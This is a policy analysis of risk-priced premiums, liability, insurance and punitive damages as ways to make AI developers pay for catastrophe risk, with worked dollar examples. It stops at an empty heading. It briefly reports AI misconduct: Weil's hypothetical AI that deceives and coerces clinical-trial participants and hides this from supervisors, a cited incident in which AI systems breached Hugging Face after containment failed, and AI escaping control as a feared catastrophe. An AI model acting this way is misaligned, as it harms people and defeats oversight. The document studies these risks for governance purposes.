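# Risk-Priced Premiums as a Pigouvian Tax on AI Catastrophe Risk

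## Why liability fails for the largest AI disasters

A risk-priced premium is a charge that a government would collect from companies developing advanced AI, in proportion to the harm it expects their systems to cause. The proposal addresses catastrophes such as a pandemic that someone engineers with a model's help, the sabotage of power grids or financial networks, or AI systems escaping human control. In most industries, the law deals with dangerous conduct through liability, which makes whoever causes an accident pay for it afterwards. This works only if the injurer has the money. No company has enough to cover the worst outcomes under discussion, and after human extinction there would be no courts or claimants. Advocates of pricing the risk would therefore collect before the harm occurs (ex ante) rather than after (ex post). They disagree about how much to collect, on what, and whether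 the payer should get anything in return. Their arguments draw on the economics of car crashes, oil spills and nuclear plants.

### Externalities and the Pigouvian tax

An externality is a cost or benefit that an activity imposes on people who have no part in the decision to undertake it. A factory owner who discharges waste into a river counts the price of labour and materials but not the fishermen's lost catch, so he discharges more than he would if the loss were his own. The textbook remedy is to charge him a tax equal to the harm. Economists call this a corrective tax, or a Pigouvian tax after A. C. Pigou. In *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, the Harvard legal economist Shavell (2010) dates the modern interest in such taxes from Pigou's work. Under the tax, the factory owner may still discharge waste, but he does so only when the benefit to him exceeds the total cost to everyone.

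The legal scholar Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that the main problem with the most advanced AI systems is that their developers create risks, some of them catastrophic, that other people bear. He would rely first on liability rather than a tax. A carbon tax is practical because economists can estimate the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, but nobody has a comparable figure for a decision inside an AI laboratory. Investigators could, however, probably trace much of the eventual harm to a particular system and its developer.

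Shavell's model gives that preference some support. A court only has to measure harm that has happened, while a tax authority has to estimate harm that might happen. To do that well, it would need every variable that matters, such as the strength of an oil tanker's hull or the training of its crew. A tax based only on the amount of oil carried gives the shipowner no reason to improve either. Shavell concludes that the state should make full use of liability and add a tax only to make up for injurers who escape suit. But Shavell assumes that an injurer who loses in court can pay. That assumption is doubtful for AI catastrophes, and the case for charging in advance depends largely on its being false.

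### Care, activity and a worked example

Following Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), economists of accident law distinguish between care, which is how cautiously someone does something, and activity, which is how much of it they do. For a driver, care includes speed, and activity is miles driven. For an AI developer, care covers testing, security and safeguards, while activity covers how many models it trains and how large they are.

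Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the court thinks was due. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, shows that both rules can lead injurers to take the right amount of care, but that negligence leads them to do too much of the risky activity, because a careful injurer pays nothing for the harm that care did not prevent.

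In a hypothetical case, a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) would earn its developer $150bn but carry a 1% chance of a disaster costing $10tn. Precautions costing $30bn would cut that chance to 0.2%.

The expected loss, meaning the probability of the harm multiplied by its size in money, is $100bn without the precautions and $20bn with them. The precautions cost $30bn and remove $80bn of expected loss, so they are worth taking. If we measure the run's benefit by the developer's earnings, society gains $100bn from a run with precautions ($150bn less $30bn and $20bn) and $50bn from a run without them ($150bn less $100bn).

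Let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident given that spending, and h the harm. The efficient level of care minimises x + p(x)h, and the activity is worth undertaking if its benefit exceeds that minimum. A developer that expected to pay for all the harm it caused would make the same calculation and choose the efficient level of care.

### The judgment-proof problem

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls an injurer judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full the damages for which it is liable. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would leave him owing $100,000 the same as one that would leave him owing $30,000, because he loses everything in either case. An electricity company with $100m in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and then underspend on its safety, because the company can lose only the $100m. In the notation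 above, an injurer with assets y smaller than h minimises x + p(x)y, which leaves out the harm beyond y.

Suppose the developer in the example has $500bn in assets. Its expected liability is then 1% of $500bn, or $5bn, and the precautions would lower it to $1bn.

| In $bn, except the first row | Without precautions | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 1% | 0.2% |
| Cost of precautions | 0 | 30 |
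| Expected loss to society | 100 | 20 |
| Precautions plus expected loss | 100 | 50 |
| Developer's expected liability | 5 | 1 |
| Precautions plus expected liability | 5 | 31 |

The precautions would cost the developer $30bn and reduce its expected liability by only $4bn, so it skips them. It would need $3.75tn in assets before they paid for themselves. Liability also fails to stop runs that should not happen. A run that would earn $40bn is not worth doing if it costs society $50bn even with precautions, but the developer goes ahead because its own expected cost without them is only $5bn.

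A negligence rule narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Under negligence, a firm that takes due care escapes liability altogether, whereas under strict liability, care only makes liability less likely. Shavell therefore finds that firms start taking proper care at a lower level of wealth under negligence, which here means $3tn rather than $3.75tn. A smaller effect also encourages care, because a firm that spends its own money on care is partly spending money it might have lost in court anyway. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) credits this point to the economist T. Randolph Beard and adds, following Shavell, that the effect matters less the rarer the accident. For the developer above, it is worth about $60m, compared with the $30bn cost of care.

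Suppose the government charges the developer the expected loss before the run begins, which is $100bn without precautions and $20bn with them. Taking the precautions cuts the developer's total outlay from $100bn to $50bn, so it takes them. A firm with $500bn can pay either charge, although it could never pay $10tn. Shavell notes in a footnote that a firm can often pay a tax in full when it could not pay for the harm itself, because the tax depends on expected harm. The information problem remains, however. A flat charge of $100bn, regardless of precautions, would still deter runs that earn less than that, but it would give the developer no added reason to take precautions.

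### Remedies short of a new charge

Insurance turns rare, large losses into regular payments, but a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy it. At a fair price, cover for the full $10tn would cost the developer $100bn, of which $95bn would pay for losses it would not otherwise bear. Shavell shows that compulsory insurance corrects firms' levels of both care and activity under strict liability if insurers can observe how careful their customers are and price accordingly. If they cannot, compulsory cover reduces care, because the insured firm no longer has even its own assets at risk.

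Insurers also don't sell policies large enough for the largest AI disasters. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a professional interest in insuring AI, estimates that no single company assembles more than $20bn of cover commercially. The surplus behind all property and casualty insurance in the United States is about $1.1tn. Existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which together include much of what people fear from AI.

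A government could instead admit only firms rich enough to pay for the harm they might cause. Shavell objects that this rule excludes firms that could afford the expected loss but not the actual one. For example, a chemical plant that might do millions of dollars of damage, but whose expected losses are only $100,000, should operate if its owner would pay $100,000 to run it. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns again that asset requirements can exclude parties who should take part. A requirement to hold enough assets to cover a $10tn harm would exclude every AI developer.

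Lawmakers could also extend liability to others who can pay. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the rest of the industry cover any damages a bankrupt developer could not, with each firm paying in proportion to its own riskiness. Eight developers with $500bn each would together have $4tn at stake. That is just enough to justify the precautions in the example (0.8% of $4tn is $32bn), provided the other seven can get the eighth to take them.

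Safety regulators can insist on precautions whatever a firm is worth. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) therefore counts a firm's inability to pay for the harm it causes as one of four considerations in choosing between regulation and liability. But rules are only as good as the regulator's knowledge, and a firm that complies with them still pays nothing for the risk that remains, so it may do too much of the activity. Two AI-specific proposals try to keep a price on that risk. Weil favours punitive damages after near misses, and *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) proposes a compulsory government indemnity with a premium scaled to risk.

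### Who can pay, and who is left to be paid

How badly liability fails depends on the size of the harm. A large company could pay for some terrible disasters. Friedman cites an estimate of $125bn for the damage done by Hurricane Katrina, which a developer with $500bn could cover. Using figures from mid-2025, Trout thought it extremely unlikely that a $20bn judgment would exceed what Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon could pay, but very plausible that it would bankrupt smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere. He concluded that, for the major developers, inability to pay matters less than other distortions, such as the race for market share and the fact that safety research also benefits competitors. That conclusion holds for harms of about the size that insurers could cover, but not for a harm 500 times larger.

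Some harms would be so large that only a state could pay for them, by borrowing and taxing, and perhaps only in part. Friedman compares such harms to the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16tn. The hypothetical $10tn disaster is in the same range. Trout points out that no government can credibly promise to withhold relief after a major disaster, so the state is already the insurer of last resort, whether or not it has collected any payment for that role. Taxpayers then bear the loss, and many of them will be among the victims.

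If an AI disaster caused human extinction or a collapse that destroyed the legal system, no court could make the developer compensate victims. Trout notes that governments, like firms, are judgment-proof against existential risks. The developer's expected liability for such an event is therefore zero rather than a few billion dollars. Extinction would also kill its owners and staff. That gives them some reason to be careful, but only to the extent that they value their own lives and the lives of people they care about.

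Liability aims to deter people from taking excessive risks before an accident and to compensate victims afterwards. A single damages payment does both when the injurer can afford it. Shavell treats the two aims as distinct problems with distinct remedies, since a public fund can compensate victims fully without making the injurer any less reckless. Deterrence also doesn't require compensation, because it comes from making the injurer pay, whoever receives the money. In a footnote to his survey of accident law, Shavell observes that if injurers paid the state for the harm they caused and victims bore their own losses, both sides would choose the right levels of care and activity.

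When only a state can cover the harm, public money can compensate the victims, but something else has to deter the developer. Extinction would leave no one to compensate, so deterrence is the only aim left. The threat of a court judgment cannot deter the developer, because no court would survive to issue one. The developer therefore has to pay for extinction risk in advance. Setting a dollar value on extinction is a separate and harder question.

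### Premium, tax and fee

Writers on AI risk use "premium", "tax" and "fee" loosely. The three differ in whether the payer gets a promise in return, and in whether the amount depends on the harm the payer might do or on the cost of supervising the payer.

| Charge | Promise in return | What sets the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | Yes: an indemnity, by which the state pays claims that would otherwise fall on the developer | Expected harm |
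| Risk tax | None | Expected harm |
| Cost-recovery fee | None | The regulator's spending |

With the precautions in place, an expected-loss premium on the training run would be $20bn. A loaded premium would deliberately add an extra amount, called the loading. A risk tax might also be $20bn, but the developer would remain liable for whatever a court could take from it. A cost-recovery fee would cover the regulator's cost of supervising the run. If that cost were $20m, the fee would be $20m whether the expected loss was $20bn or $100bn, so the fee would give the developer no reason to prefer the safer run.

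"Pigouvian tax" describes what a charge does, not its legal form, so a premium can be one. Trout calls his charge an indemnity fee and, viewed another way, a Pigouvian tax. Under this report's definitions, it is a premium.

The promised indemnity is worth less to the developer than its size suggests. In a $10tn disaster it saves the developer at most its own $500bn, a benefit with an expected value of $1bn if the developer has taken the precautions. Most of the payout would go to victims who would otherwise have gone uncompensated. After extinction nobody could claim the indemnity, and Trout accepts that for literally existential risks the premium's purpose is no longer insurance.

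## The case for a premium equal to expected loss

In 2024, Trout proposed the AI Disaster Insurance Program, which would charge developers a premium equal to expected loss and give them a government indemnity in return. Trout also calls the program a Pigouvian tax. Trout was an independent researcher at the time and later joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

### How the program would work

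Lawmakers would first make developers strictly liable for AI disasters and the only parties victims could sue. Trout's reason is that developers can prevent such disasters more cheaply than anyone else. Every developer training a model above a threshold of effective compute (training computation adjusted for algorithmic efficiency) would have to join the program. The government would then set the premium in four steps.

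1. An agency, perhaps the Department of Homeland Security, estimates how much harm each of several disaster scenarios would do.
2. It surveys independent experts, insurers, other agencies and the developers themselves about how likely each scenario is. A typical question would ask for the chance of a given disaster, within a given period, from a model trained on a given amount of compute.
3. The agency combines the answers with its estimates of harm to draw up a schedule of premiums.
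4. A developer pays the scheduled premium for each training run. The schedule stays fixed until the next survey, perhaps a year later.

To encourage honest answers, Trout would pay respondents under the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that rewards answers that turn out to be more common than other respondents predicted.

If scenario i has probability pᵢ and would cause harm hᵢ, the expected loss from a run is the sum of pᵢhᵢ over all scenarios. The running example has one scenario, a 1% chance of a $10tn disaster, so the expected loss, and therefore the premium, is $100bn.

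A developer that skipped the last survey could not train a frontier model until it took part in another. Trout expects the survey to cost less than official risk assessments backed by inspections. He also thinks it would be safer, because a developer could report how dangerous it believes a model is without revealing the private information behind that estimate. Part of the revenue would fund safety research. The program would expire on a set date, or shift responsibility back to private firms as they became able to take it on.

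Governments usually support insurance markets less directly, for example by reinsuring private insurers. Trout prefers an indemnity because it leaves no insurer between the state and the developer, so the state can influence the developer's incentives directly.

### Why an indemnity that nobody can collect still deters

People buy insurance for the payout, so no one would willingly buy a policy that could never pay. The government's indemnity could not pay out after extinction, which is one reason to make it compulsory. The premium still deters the developer, who pays it before the run begins, while the developer has the money and the government exists to collect it. If the premium depends on the chance of disaster, the developer can pay less by making disaster less likely, whether or not the state could later keep its promise.

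In the running example, spending $30bn on precautions lowers the premium by $80bn, so the developer takes the precautions and keeps $100bn of its $150bn earnings. It would make the same choice if the $10tn were the government's valuation of a disaster that left no survivors. It would also abandon any run that earned less than $50bn, which is what the run costs society even with the precautions.

The indemnity is still useful in smaller disasters, where victims survive to claim. But it also shields the developer from lawsuits, which removes whatever caution the threat of being sued produced. Economists call this moral hazard. The premium has to replace that lost incentive to be careful.

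### Why the premium has to respond to precautions

A premium replaces that incentive only if it falls when the developer takes more care. The table compares an expected-loss premium with two flat fees, one equal to the expected loss of a careless run and the other equal to the expected loss of a careful run. In all three cases, the state fully indemnifies the developer.

| In $bn | Without precautions | With precautions |
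|---|---|---|
| Earnings from the run | 150 | 150 |
| Cost of precautions | 0 | 30 |
| Developer keeps, paying expected-loss premium | 50 | 100 |
| Developer keeps, paying flat fee of 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Developer keeps, paying flat fee of 20 | 130 | 100 |

Under either flat fee, the developer is $30bn better off without the precautions. Its incentive to take them is even weaker than under ordinary liability, because the indemnity removes the $4bn in expected liability that an unindemnified developer with $500bn in assets would save by taking them.

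Flat fees also lead to the wrong amount of activity. A $20bn fee lets a developer go ahead with a careless run that earns $40bn but has an expected loss of $100bn. A $100bn fee stops a run that would earn $60bn, even if the run would leave society $10bn better off when done with precautions.

Suppose the developer spends x on care and pays a premium T(x). To minimise x + T(x), it keeps spending until another dollar of care lowers the premium by only a dollar. The socially optimal level of care is where another dollar lowers the expected loss, p(x)h, by only a dollar. The developer chooses that level if the premium falls as fast as the expected loss, or T′(x) = p′(x)h. Adding a fixed sum to the premium wouldn't change how much care the developer takes, but it might change whether the run goes ahead.

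The premium doesn't always have to be exact. The precautions in the example are all or nothing, so any discount above $30bn is enough to induce them. An assessor who recognised only half of the $80bn reduction in expected loss would offer a $40bn discount, and the developer would still take the precautions. If the assessor recognised only a third, the discount would be about $27bn and the developer would skip them.

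Trout criticises the fees that the United States charged nuclear operators for their indemnity. The government multiplied each plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate, so an operator could lower its fee only by choosing a smaller plant at the design stage, not by running the plant more safely.

Trout's own schedule has a similar weakness, because it depends on effective compute and his sample survey question does not mention safeguards. Two developers training models of the same size would pay the same premium even if only one had taken precautions. The survey's experts might notice and lower their estimates the following year, but the careful developer's rivals would then get the same reduction. Trout briefly mentions an "individualized" fee when he suggests ignoring a developer's own survey answers in calculating what it owes. Individual fees could reward precautions, but someone would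 have to verify them, and the survey is supposed to reduce the need for inspections.

Weil prefers liability to a tax partly because of this problem. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he told the podcast host Filan that two AI systems of the same size, unlike two tonnes of carbon dioxide, may differ greatly in how dangerous they are. He wants to tax misalignment (an AI system's pursuit of goals its makers did not intend) rather than AI in general. He added that if a government could measure a system's risk perfectly before release, it could simply allow or forbid the release, though uncertainty about the benefits might still justify a tax.

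Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that crude pricing is better than none. He accepts that insurers lose a key tool for encouraging care if premiums ignore precautions, but argues that premiums still rise with activity and so restrain it. He points out that cyber insurers make money by relying on rough indicators such as a customer's size and industry. Their profits show that they can predict total losses, but don't show that their customers have become more careful. Trout is now designing a federal backstop for AI disasters costing more than about $10bn, according to *Cristian Trout*, a MATS page recruiting junior researchers for the project. He calls better forecasting of such losses the critical challenge, and warns that a poorly designed backstop would simply subsidise AI companies.

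### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would try to deter the same risks without setting a price in advance. Courts sometimes award punitive damages on top of compensation. He proposes that they do so when an AI system causes harm that its developer can afford to pay for, but the way it happened suggests the system could easily have caused a catastrophe.

He imagines an AI system in charge of a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm. A jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1tn, an expected loss of $2bn. The court divides that sum among the injured participants, so each receives $20m in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

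Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages to Mitigate Catastrophic AI Risk*, gives a general formula for a plaintiff's punitive award:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for. C_P is the plaintiff's own loss, and C_T is the total payable harm the developer's conduct could have been expected to cause. E_P measures how much precautions to protect this plaintiff would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe, and E_A is the average of E_P across all payable harms. In the clinical trial, each participant suffered a hundredth of the payable harm. If their injuries were equally relevant to the catastrophic risk, each would receive a hundredth of the $2bn.

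The formula is meant to make developers pay for the catastrophic risk they create, however many small accidents occur. A developer that made small accidents rarer without making catastrophe less likely would expect to pay the same punitive damages as before. But a developer that eliminated payable accidents altogether would owe nothing, Weil notes, because nobody could sue.

Trout raises four objections to this proposal. First, he says that courts have never used punitive damages this way, that doing so might violate constitutional due process, and that the change would affect all of tort law. Current doctrine requires malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to let punitive damages greatly exceed compensation. In the clinical trial, punitive damages are 200 times as large as compensation. Weil largely agrees about how judges would act. He told Filan that courts probably wouldn't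 make the change on their own, but that legislatures could, and that a statute giving developers clear notice might ease the constitutional problem.

Trout also doubts that courts could estimate catastrophic risks well. He expects their figures to be improvised and inconsistent, and to leave out much of what experts know. Weil replies that deterrence depends on what developers expect to pay, so juries can make errors as long as the errors don't lean consistently in one direction. He adds that any policy for reducing AI risk needs an estimate of that risk, and that a jury at least knows how one system failed. That advantage is limited because his formula uses the risk that a reasonable developer would have seen before the failure. Evaluators can use the failure to decide which dangers to investigate, but they are not supposed to raise their probabilities because of it. Trout's survey has to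 produce much the same probabilities without a failure as evidence, so this objection applies to both proposals.

His objection about incentives is stronger. A developer that faces uncertain damages in a future lawsuit has little idea which precautions are worth buying, and may decide that good lawyers are a better investment than safety. If its premium depended on its precautions, it would know beforehand how much each one would save.

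The remaining objection is that harms correlated with uninsurable risks may be hard to find. Weil himself concedes in *The limits of liability* (2024) that punitive damages would not work against catastrophic risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots, his term for smaller harms that reveal a larger danger. He also told Filan that he worries developers might remove the small failures without reducing the catastrophic risk. He does not think courts would need many near misses, or even any, so long as developers expected them. But he wants a high probability that each dangerous system would have a near miss before it caused a catastrophe.

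The probability has to be high. If the clinical-trial failure had only a 10% chance of happening, punitive damages of $2bn would cost the developer $200m in expectation, a tenth of the risk it created. The court would have to award $20bn for the expected damages to equal that risk. Weil's formula could produce that figure, because it divides by the payable harm that the developer should have expected. However, he then suggests that juries estimate that expected harm from the harm the system actually did.

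Awards on that scale bring back the judgment-proof problem. In the running example, the training run has an expected loss of $100bn without precautions. If the chance of a near miss were 10%, the court would have to award $1tn, twice the developer's assets. The developer could pay in full only if the chance were at least 20%.

A premium avoids this difficulty because the developer pays whether or not anything goes wrong. But it requires experts to foresee the danger, and they are more likely to misjudge a danger that gives no warning.

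### Mandatory private insurance and where it stops

Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, proposes another way of making developers pay in advance: requiring them to buy liability insurance. He prefers this to the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives that would require the largest developers to hire licensed private auditors. He argues that an auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies had before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer would lose its own money if it judged a dangerous developer to be safe.

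The government would set the minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay. Insurers would judge which models were safe, using their own specialists or outside evaluators, so the government wouldn't need to. They could refuse to continue cover until a developer fixed a problem. They would base the premium on the model's training compute, its results in capability and safety evaluations, and how widely the developer deployed it. Policies would run for a year and cover the developer's whole operation, but a new frontier training run or the public release of a model's weights would trigger a reassessment. Insurers would charge more for a system that was hard to evaluate, a surcharge Weil calls a tax on opacity.

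This would provide the individual pricing missing from Trout's schedule, but only for losses that insurers can pay, which Weil calls the insurable layer. For larger losses, he concedes, the insurer is as judgment-proof as the developer and has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He told Filan that existing policies reached about $10bn, and Trout later estimated that one company could buy $20bn of cover. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, including Weil, think insurers could offer businesses billions of dollars of explicit AI cover by 2030 if the industry cooperates (*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, 2026). They expect larger disasters to need other arrangements, such as an insurer that AI developers own jointly, bonds whose investors lose money after a catastrophe, or government backstops.

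In the running example, a $20bn policy would hardly affect the developer's decision whether to spend $30bn on precautions. The insurer's expected payout for the $10tn disaster would be $200m without precautions and $40m with them, so taking them would reduce a fair premium by $160m. Even with a $1tn policy, the reduction would be only $8bn.

Weil answers that the same precautions, such as better security against model theft, stronger containment and closer monitoring of what AI agents do, often reduce both insurable and uninsurable losses. He points to the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's systems in July 2026. Weakened safeguards and failed containment caused that incident, and he thinks the worst catastrophes would involve the same failures. He is probably right that the two kinds of loss overlap. But an insured developer would spend money on these precautions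 only until another dollar saved less than a dollar of insurable losses. A precaution that mainly makes an uninsurable disaster less likely would barely lower the premium.

For larger losses, Weil suggests punitive damages, liability shared among developers, and a public backstop like the one for terrorism. Congress capped total payouts under the terrorism program at $100bn a year, and Weil notes that it could set a different cap for AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) rates a government backstop highest for the size of loss it could absorb and lowest for its political prospects, since no large AI loss has yet forced governments and insurers to agree on one.

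Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, likewise combines compulsory private insurance for the insurable layer with government cover above it. In that paper he would cap developers' liability. He doubts that a cap far above $200bn, for instance, would make developers more careful, and expects it would mainly lead them to do less. That doubt applies to his own premium too. If no further precautions were worth buying, the premium on the largest risks would reduce them by stopping runs rather than by making runs safer. The running example assumes that spending $30bn can still greatly reduce risk.

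### Certain costs and optimistic developers

In the same paper, Trout claims that insurance turns "very uncertain" costs after an accident into "very certain" costs before it. He thinks this matters because the developers that get furthest ahead are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger. Economists call this a winner's curse, after the auction bidder who wins because he has overvalued the prize.

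A risk-neutral firm that judged the probabilities correctly and could pay for any harm would treat a certain cost of $20bn and a 0.2% chance of losing $10tn as equivalent, so making the cost certain would not by itself change its behaviour. The premium makes a difference when the firm couldn't pay for the harm or underestimates its probability.

Suppose that the developer in the example could pay $10tn, but thought the chance of disaster was a tenth of its true value. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $10bn without precautions and $2bn with them. It would skip the precautions, because they cost $30bn and it would expect them to save only $8bn. If the government charged premiums based on the true probabilities, the developer would owe $100bn without precautions and $20bn with them, whatever it believed. Even if it thought the premium absurd, it would take the precautions to save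 $80bn.

Trout's claim is therefore correct for a premium that responds to precautions. The developer no longer has to believe it might harm others, because it can look up the cost on a schedule. But the schedule is fixed only until the next survey, so a developer planning several years ahead would still have to guess the cost of later runs. The developer might also be too optimistic about its own earnings. A charge for harm to others would not correct that mistake, which is one argument for requiring permission instead.

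The premium also replaces the developer's estimate of the risk with that of whoever sets the price, who can be wrong too. If the survey's experts were as optimistic as the developer, they would set premiums of $10bn and $2bn, and the developer would again skip the precautions. Trout would have independent experts far outnumber developers among the respondents to keep the answers honest, but honest experts can still be too optimistic. Weil trusts insurers to be more cautious than developers because an insurer's business depends on not underpricing risk.

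Nuclear power offers some evidence for Weil's view. By the 1970s, according to Trout, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right. The latest government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. The insurers were estimating losses they would have to pay themselves. Neither insurers nor the experts in a government survey would have comparable money at stake in estimating the chance of extinction.

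## The case for charging more than expected loss

An insurer can't stay in business by charging only expected loss, because its premiums must also cover its operating costs, the capital that backs its policies, and the chance that it has misjudged the risk. A government could likewise add a loading, or a charge above expected loss, to the premiums AI developers pay. Some of an insurer's reasons for a loading don't apply to a state, but a state might have others.

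### How insurers build a premium

For most insurance, the loading is small. Suppose an insurer covers a million drivers, each with a 1% chance of a $10,000 accident in a year. It expects to pay $100m, and if the accidents are independent, the actual total will almost always be within $3m of that. About $5m of spare capital is plenty. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the capital costs $250,000, or 0.25% of the expected loss.

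Now suppose the insurer covers a single event with a 1% chance of costing $100m. The expected loss is $1m, but the insurer needs almost $100m in reserve. At the same 5%, that capital costs about $5m a year, so the premium has to be about six times the expected loss before expenses.

Insurers charge still more when they are unsure of the probability. Trout suggests they do this to avoid a winner's curse of their own, in which they win customers by underpricing the risk.

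### What investors charge for catastrophe risk

Catastrophe bonds show how large these loadings are in practice. An insurer issues the bond, and investors' money is held in safe assets as collateral. If a specified disaster occurs, the insurer can take the money. According to the OECD, investors receive the interest on the collateral plus a fixed spread for bearing the risk. The bond's multiple is the spread divided by the expected loss.

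The *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026), from the trade publication Artemis, puts the value of outstanding bonds at a record $65.6bn at the end of June. Artemis also tracks multiples and reports estimates by the rating agency AM Best.

| Bonds | Multiple of expected loss | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New issues, 2023 | 4.54 | Artemis |
| New issues, 2024 | 3.71 | Artemis |
| New issues, part of 2025 | 3.26 | Artemis |
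| All outstanding bonds, June 2026 | 2.6 | Calculated from yields in Artemis |
| Chubb cyber bond, 2024 | 6.7 | AM Best, in Artemis |
| Chubb's more recent cyber bond | 5.4 | AM Best, in Artemis |

The June 2026 figure divides a yield of 5.98%, excluding the return on collateral, by an expected loss of 2.31%. It is based on the prices of existing bonds, so it isn't strictly comparable with the figures for new issues. But other evidence also suggests that the multiple has fallen. The consultancy Lane Financial put it at 2.13 at the end of 2025, which Artemis reports was at or below the bottom of the range for the previous 25 years.

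The fall was mainly due to a surge of new capital, according to an analysis by the reinsurer Swiss Re in Insurance Journal's *Catastrophe-Bond Risk Premia Drop to Rates Last Seen in 2022* (2026). A government that copied these multiples would therefore change its charge for reasons unrelated to AI. On the careful developer's expected loss of $20bn, the premium would have been about $91bn at the 2023 multiple and $52bn at the June 2026 one, even though the danger was the same.

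### Losses too large to spread

A government can borrow and tax after a disaster instead of setting aside $10tn before promising to pay for it, so it avoids most of a private insurer's cost of capital. But it can't spread the losses from a national disaster so thinly that each person's share is negligible, and a dollar matters more to people who have just become poorer.

Suppose the disaster cost a country a third of one year's income and everyone bore the loss equally. If halving someone's income doubles the value of an extra dollar to them, the loss of welfare is ln(1.5), or about 0.41 of a year's income, compared with 0.33 in money. The right premium would then include a loading of about 22% above expected loss, making it $24bn instead of $20bn with precautions. If halving someone's income quadruples the value of a dollar, the loading rises to 50%. This is a true surcharge, because it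 would be justified even if the agency had estimated the probability and the financial loss perfectly. But on these assumptions it is far smaller than the loading on a catastrophe bond.

### Aversion to catastrophe and missing harms

Many people think that one disaster killing a million people is worse than a million separate fatal accidents. They may have good reason to, since a disaster on that scale could also destroy hospitals, governments and the trust that people need to rebuild. The agency should include these additional harms in its estimate of the loss. Doing so corrects the expected loss rather than adding a surcharge to it.

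A loading for aversion alone is harder to defend. Suppose a government would spend up to $10m to prevent a death on the roads but set premiums that made developers spend up to $20m to prevent a death in an AI disaster. Moving money from AI precautions to road safety could then save more lives at the same cost. Voters might still prefer the higher charge, even though it would save fewer people.

Estimates can also leave out entire scenarios, or harms that are difficult to value in money. Adding a percentage to the premium corrects for this crudely and can distort the reward for precautions. Suppose the agency had missed $5bn of expected harm that the developer's precautions would not reduce. The correct premiums would be $105bn without precautions and $25bn with them. A 25% uplift would get the second figure right but raise the first to $125bn, so the developer would save $100bn by taking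 precautions that reduce expected harm by only $80bn.

### Uncertainty about the probability

Investors seem to charge extra for unfamiliar risks. Artemis reports that AM Best sees the fall in Chubb's multiple as possible evidence of a shrinking "novelty premium". Artemis also estimates that cyber bonds issued in late 2025 had multiples about 30% lower than those issued in 2024.

A state that is the only seller of compulsory cover has no rivals, so it doesn't need a margin against the winner's curse. Disagreement among experts doesn't raise expected loss. If half of them put the chance of disaster at 0.2% and half at 1.8%, and the agency trusts them equally, it should use the average of 1% and charge $100bn, the same as if they all agreed on 1%. An agency that took the geometric mean, another way of combining forecasts, would get 0.6% and charge only $60bn. Raising the premium to $100bn would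 correct that mistake by bringing it up to expected loss.

Uncertainty can make it worth waiting for better information. Suppose that, with precautions, there is a 90% chance that the run is harmless and a 10% chance that it carries a 2% risk of the disaster. The average risk is still 0.2%, so going ahead now is worth $100bn to society. Suppose also that a year's research would show which is true and that the delay would cost nothing. If the run were harmless, society would gain $120bn from it. If it were dangerous, its expected loss of $200bn would exceed that gain, and the developer should abandon it. Waiting is therefore worth $108bn on average, or $8bn more than going ahead now.

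The developer would make the same choice under an expected-loss premium that the agency updated after the research. It would pay nothing for a harmless run and would abandon a dangerous one, so it too would gain $8bn on average by waiting. A surcharge is needed to make it wait only if it has some other reason to hurry, such as a rival that might launch first.

### Racing between developers

*Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models firms that must divide limited resources between developing a product and investigating whether it is harmful. A firm that spends more on investigation is more likely to discover harm but less likely to finish the product. When firms compete for the whole market, each investigates less than a monopolist would, because investigation weakens its competitive position. Total investigation can still be higher than under a monopoly,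 because several firms are investigating. This is more likely when luck largely determines the winner, since a firm then loses little by being careful.

Racing can justify a true surcharge when caution costs a firm sales. Suppose the $30bn precautions would delay the developer's launch and shift $60bn of its $150bn earnings to a rival that served customers equally well. The rival would gain the $60bn the developer lost, so the precautions would still be worth taking for society. But they would now cost the developer $90bn and reduce its expected-loss premium by only $80bn, so it would skip them. A loading of more than 12.5% on every dollar of expected loss would make the precautions profitable for the developer. If all developers had to take the precautions, none would lose sales to a less careful rival, and the surcharge would be unnecessary.

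Figueroa and colleagues also identify a danger in charging too much for known harms. In their model, the regulator can fine a firm only if someone has proved that its product is harmful. If the fine would take all the firm's profit, the firm gains nothing by investigating. An AI developer would have a similar reason not to test its models if bad results raised its premium but skipping the tests did not. The agency could avoid this by basing the premium for an untested model on the average danger of similar models. AI developers also have more to gain from testing than the firms in the paper, which focuses on products that are hard to modify, because a developer that finds a problem can often add safeguards.

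### Liability above actual harm

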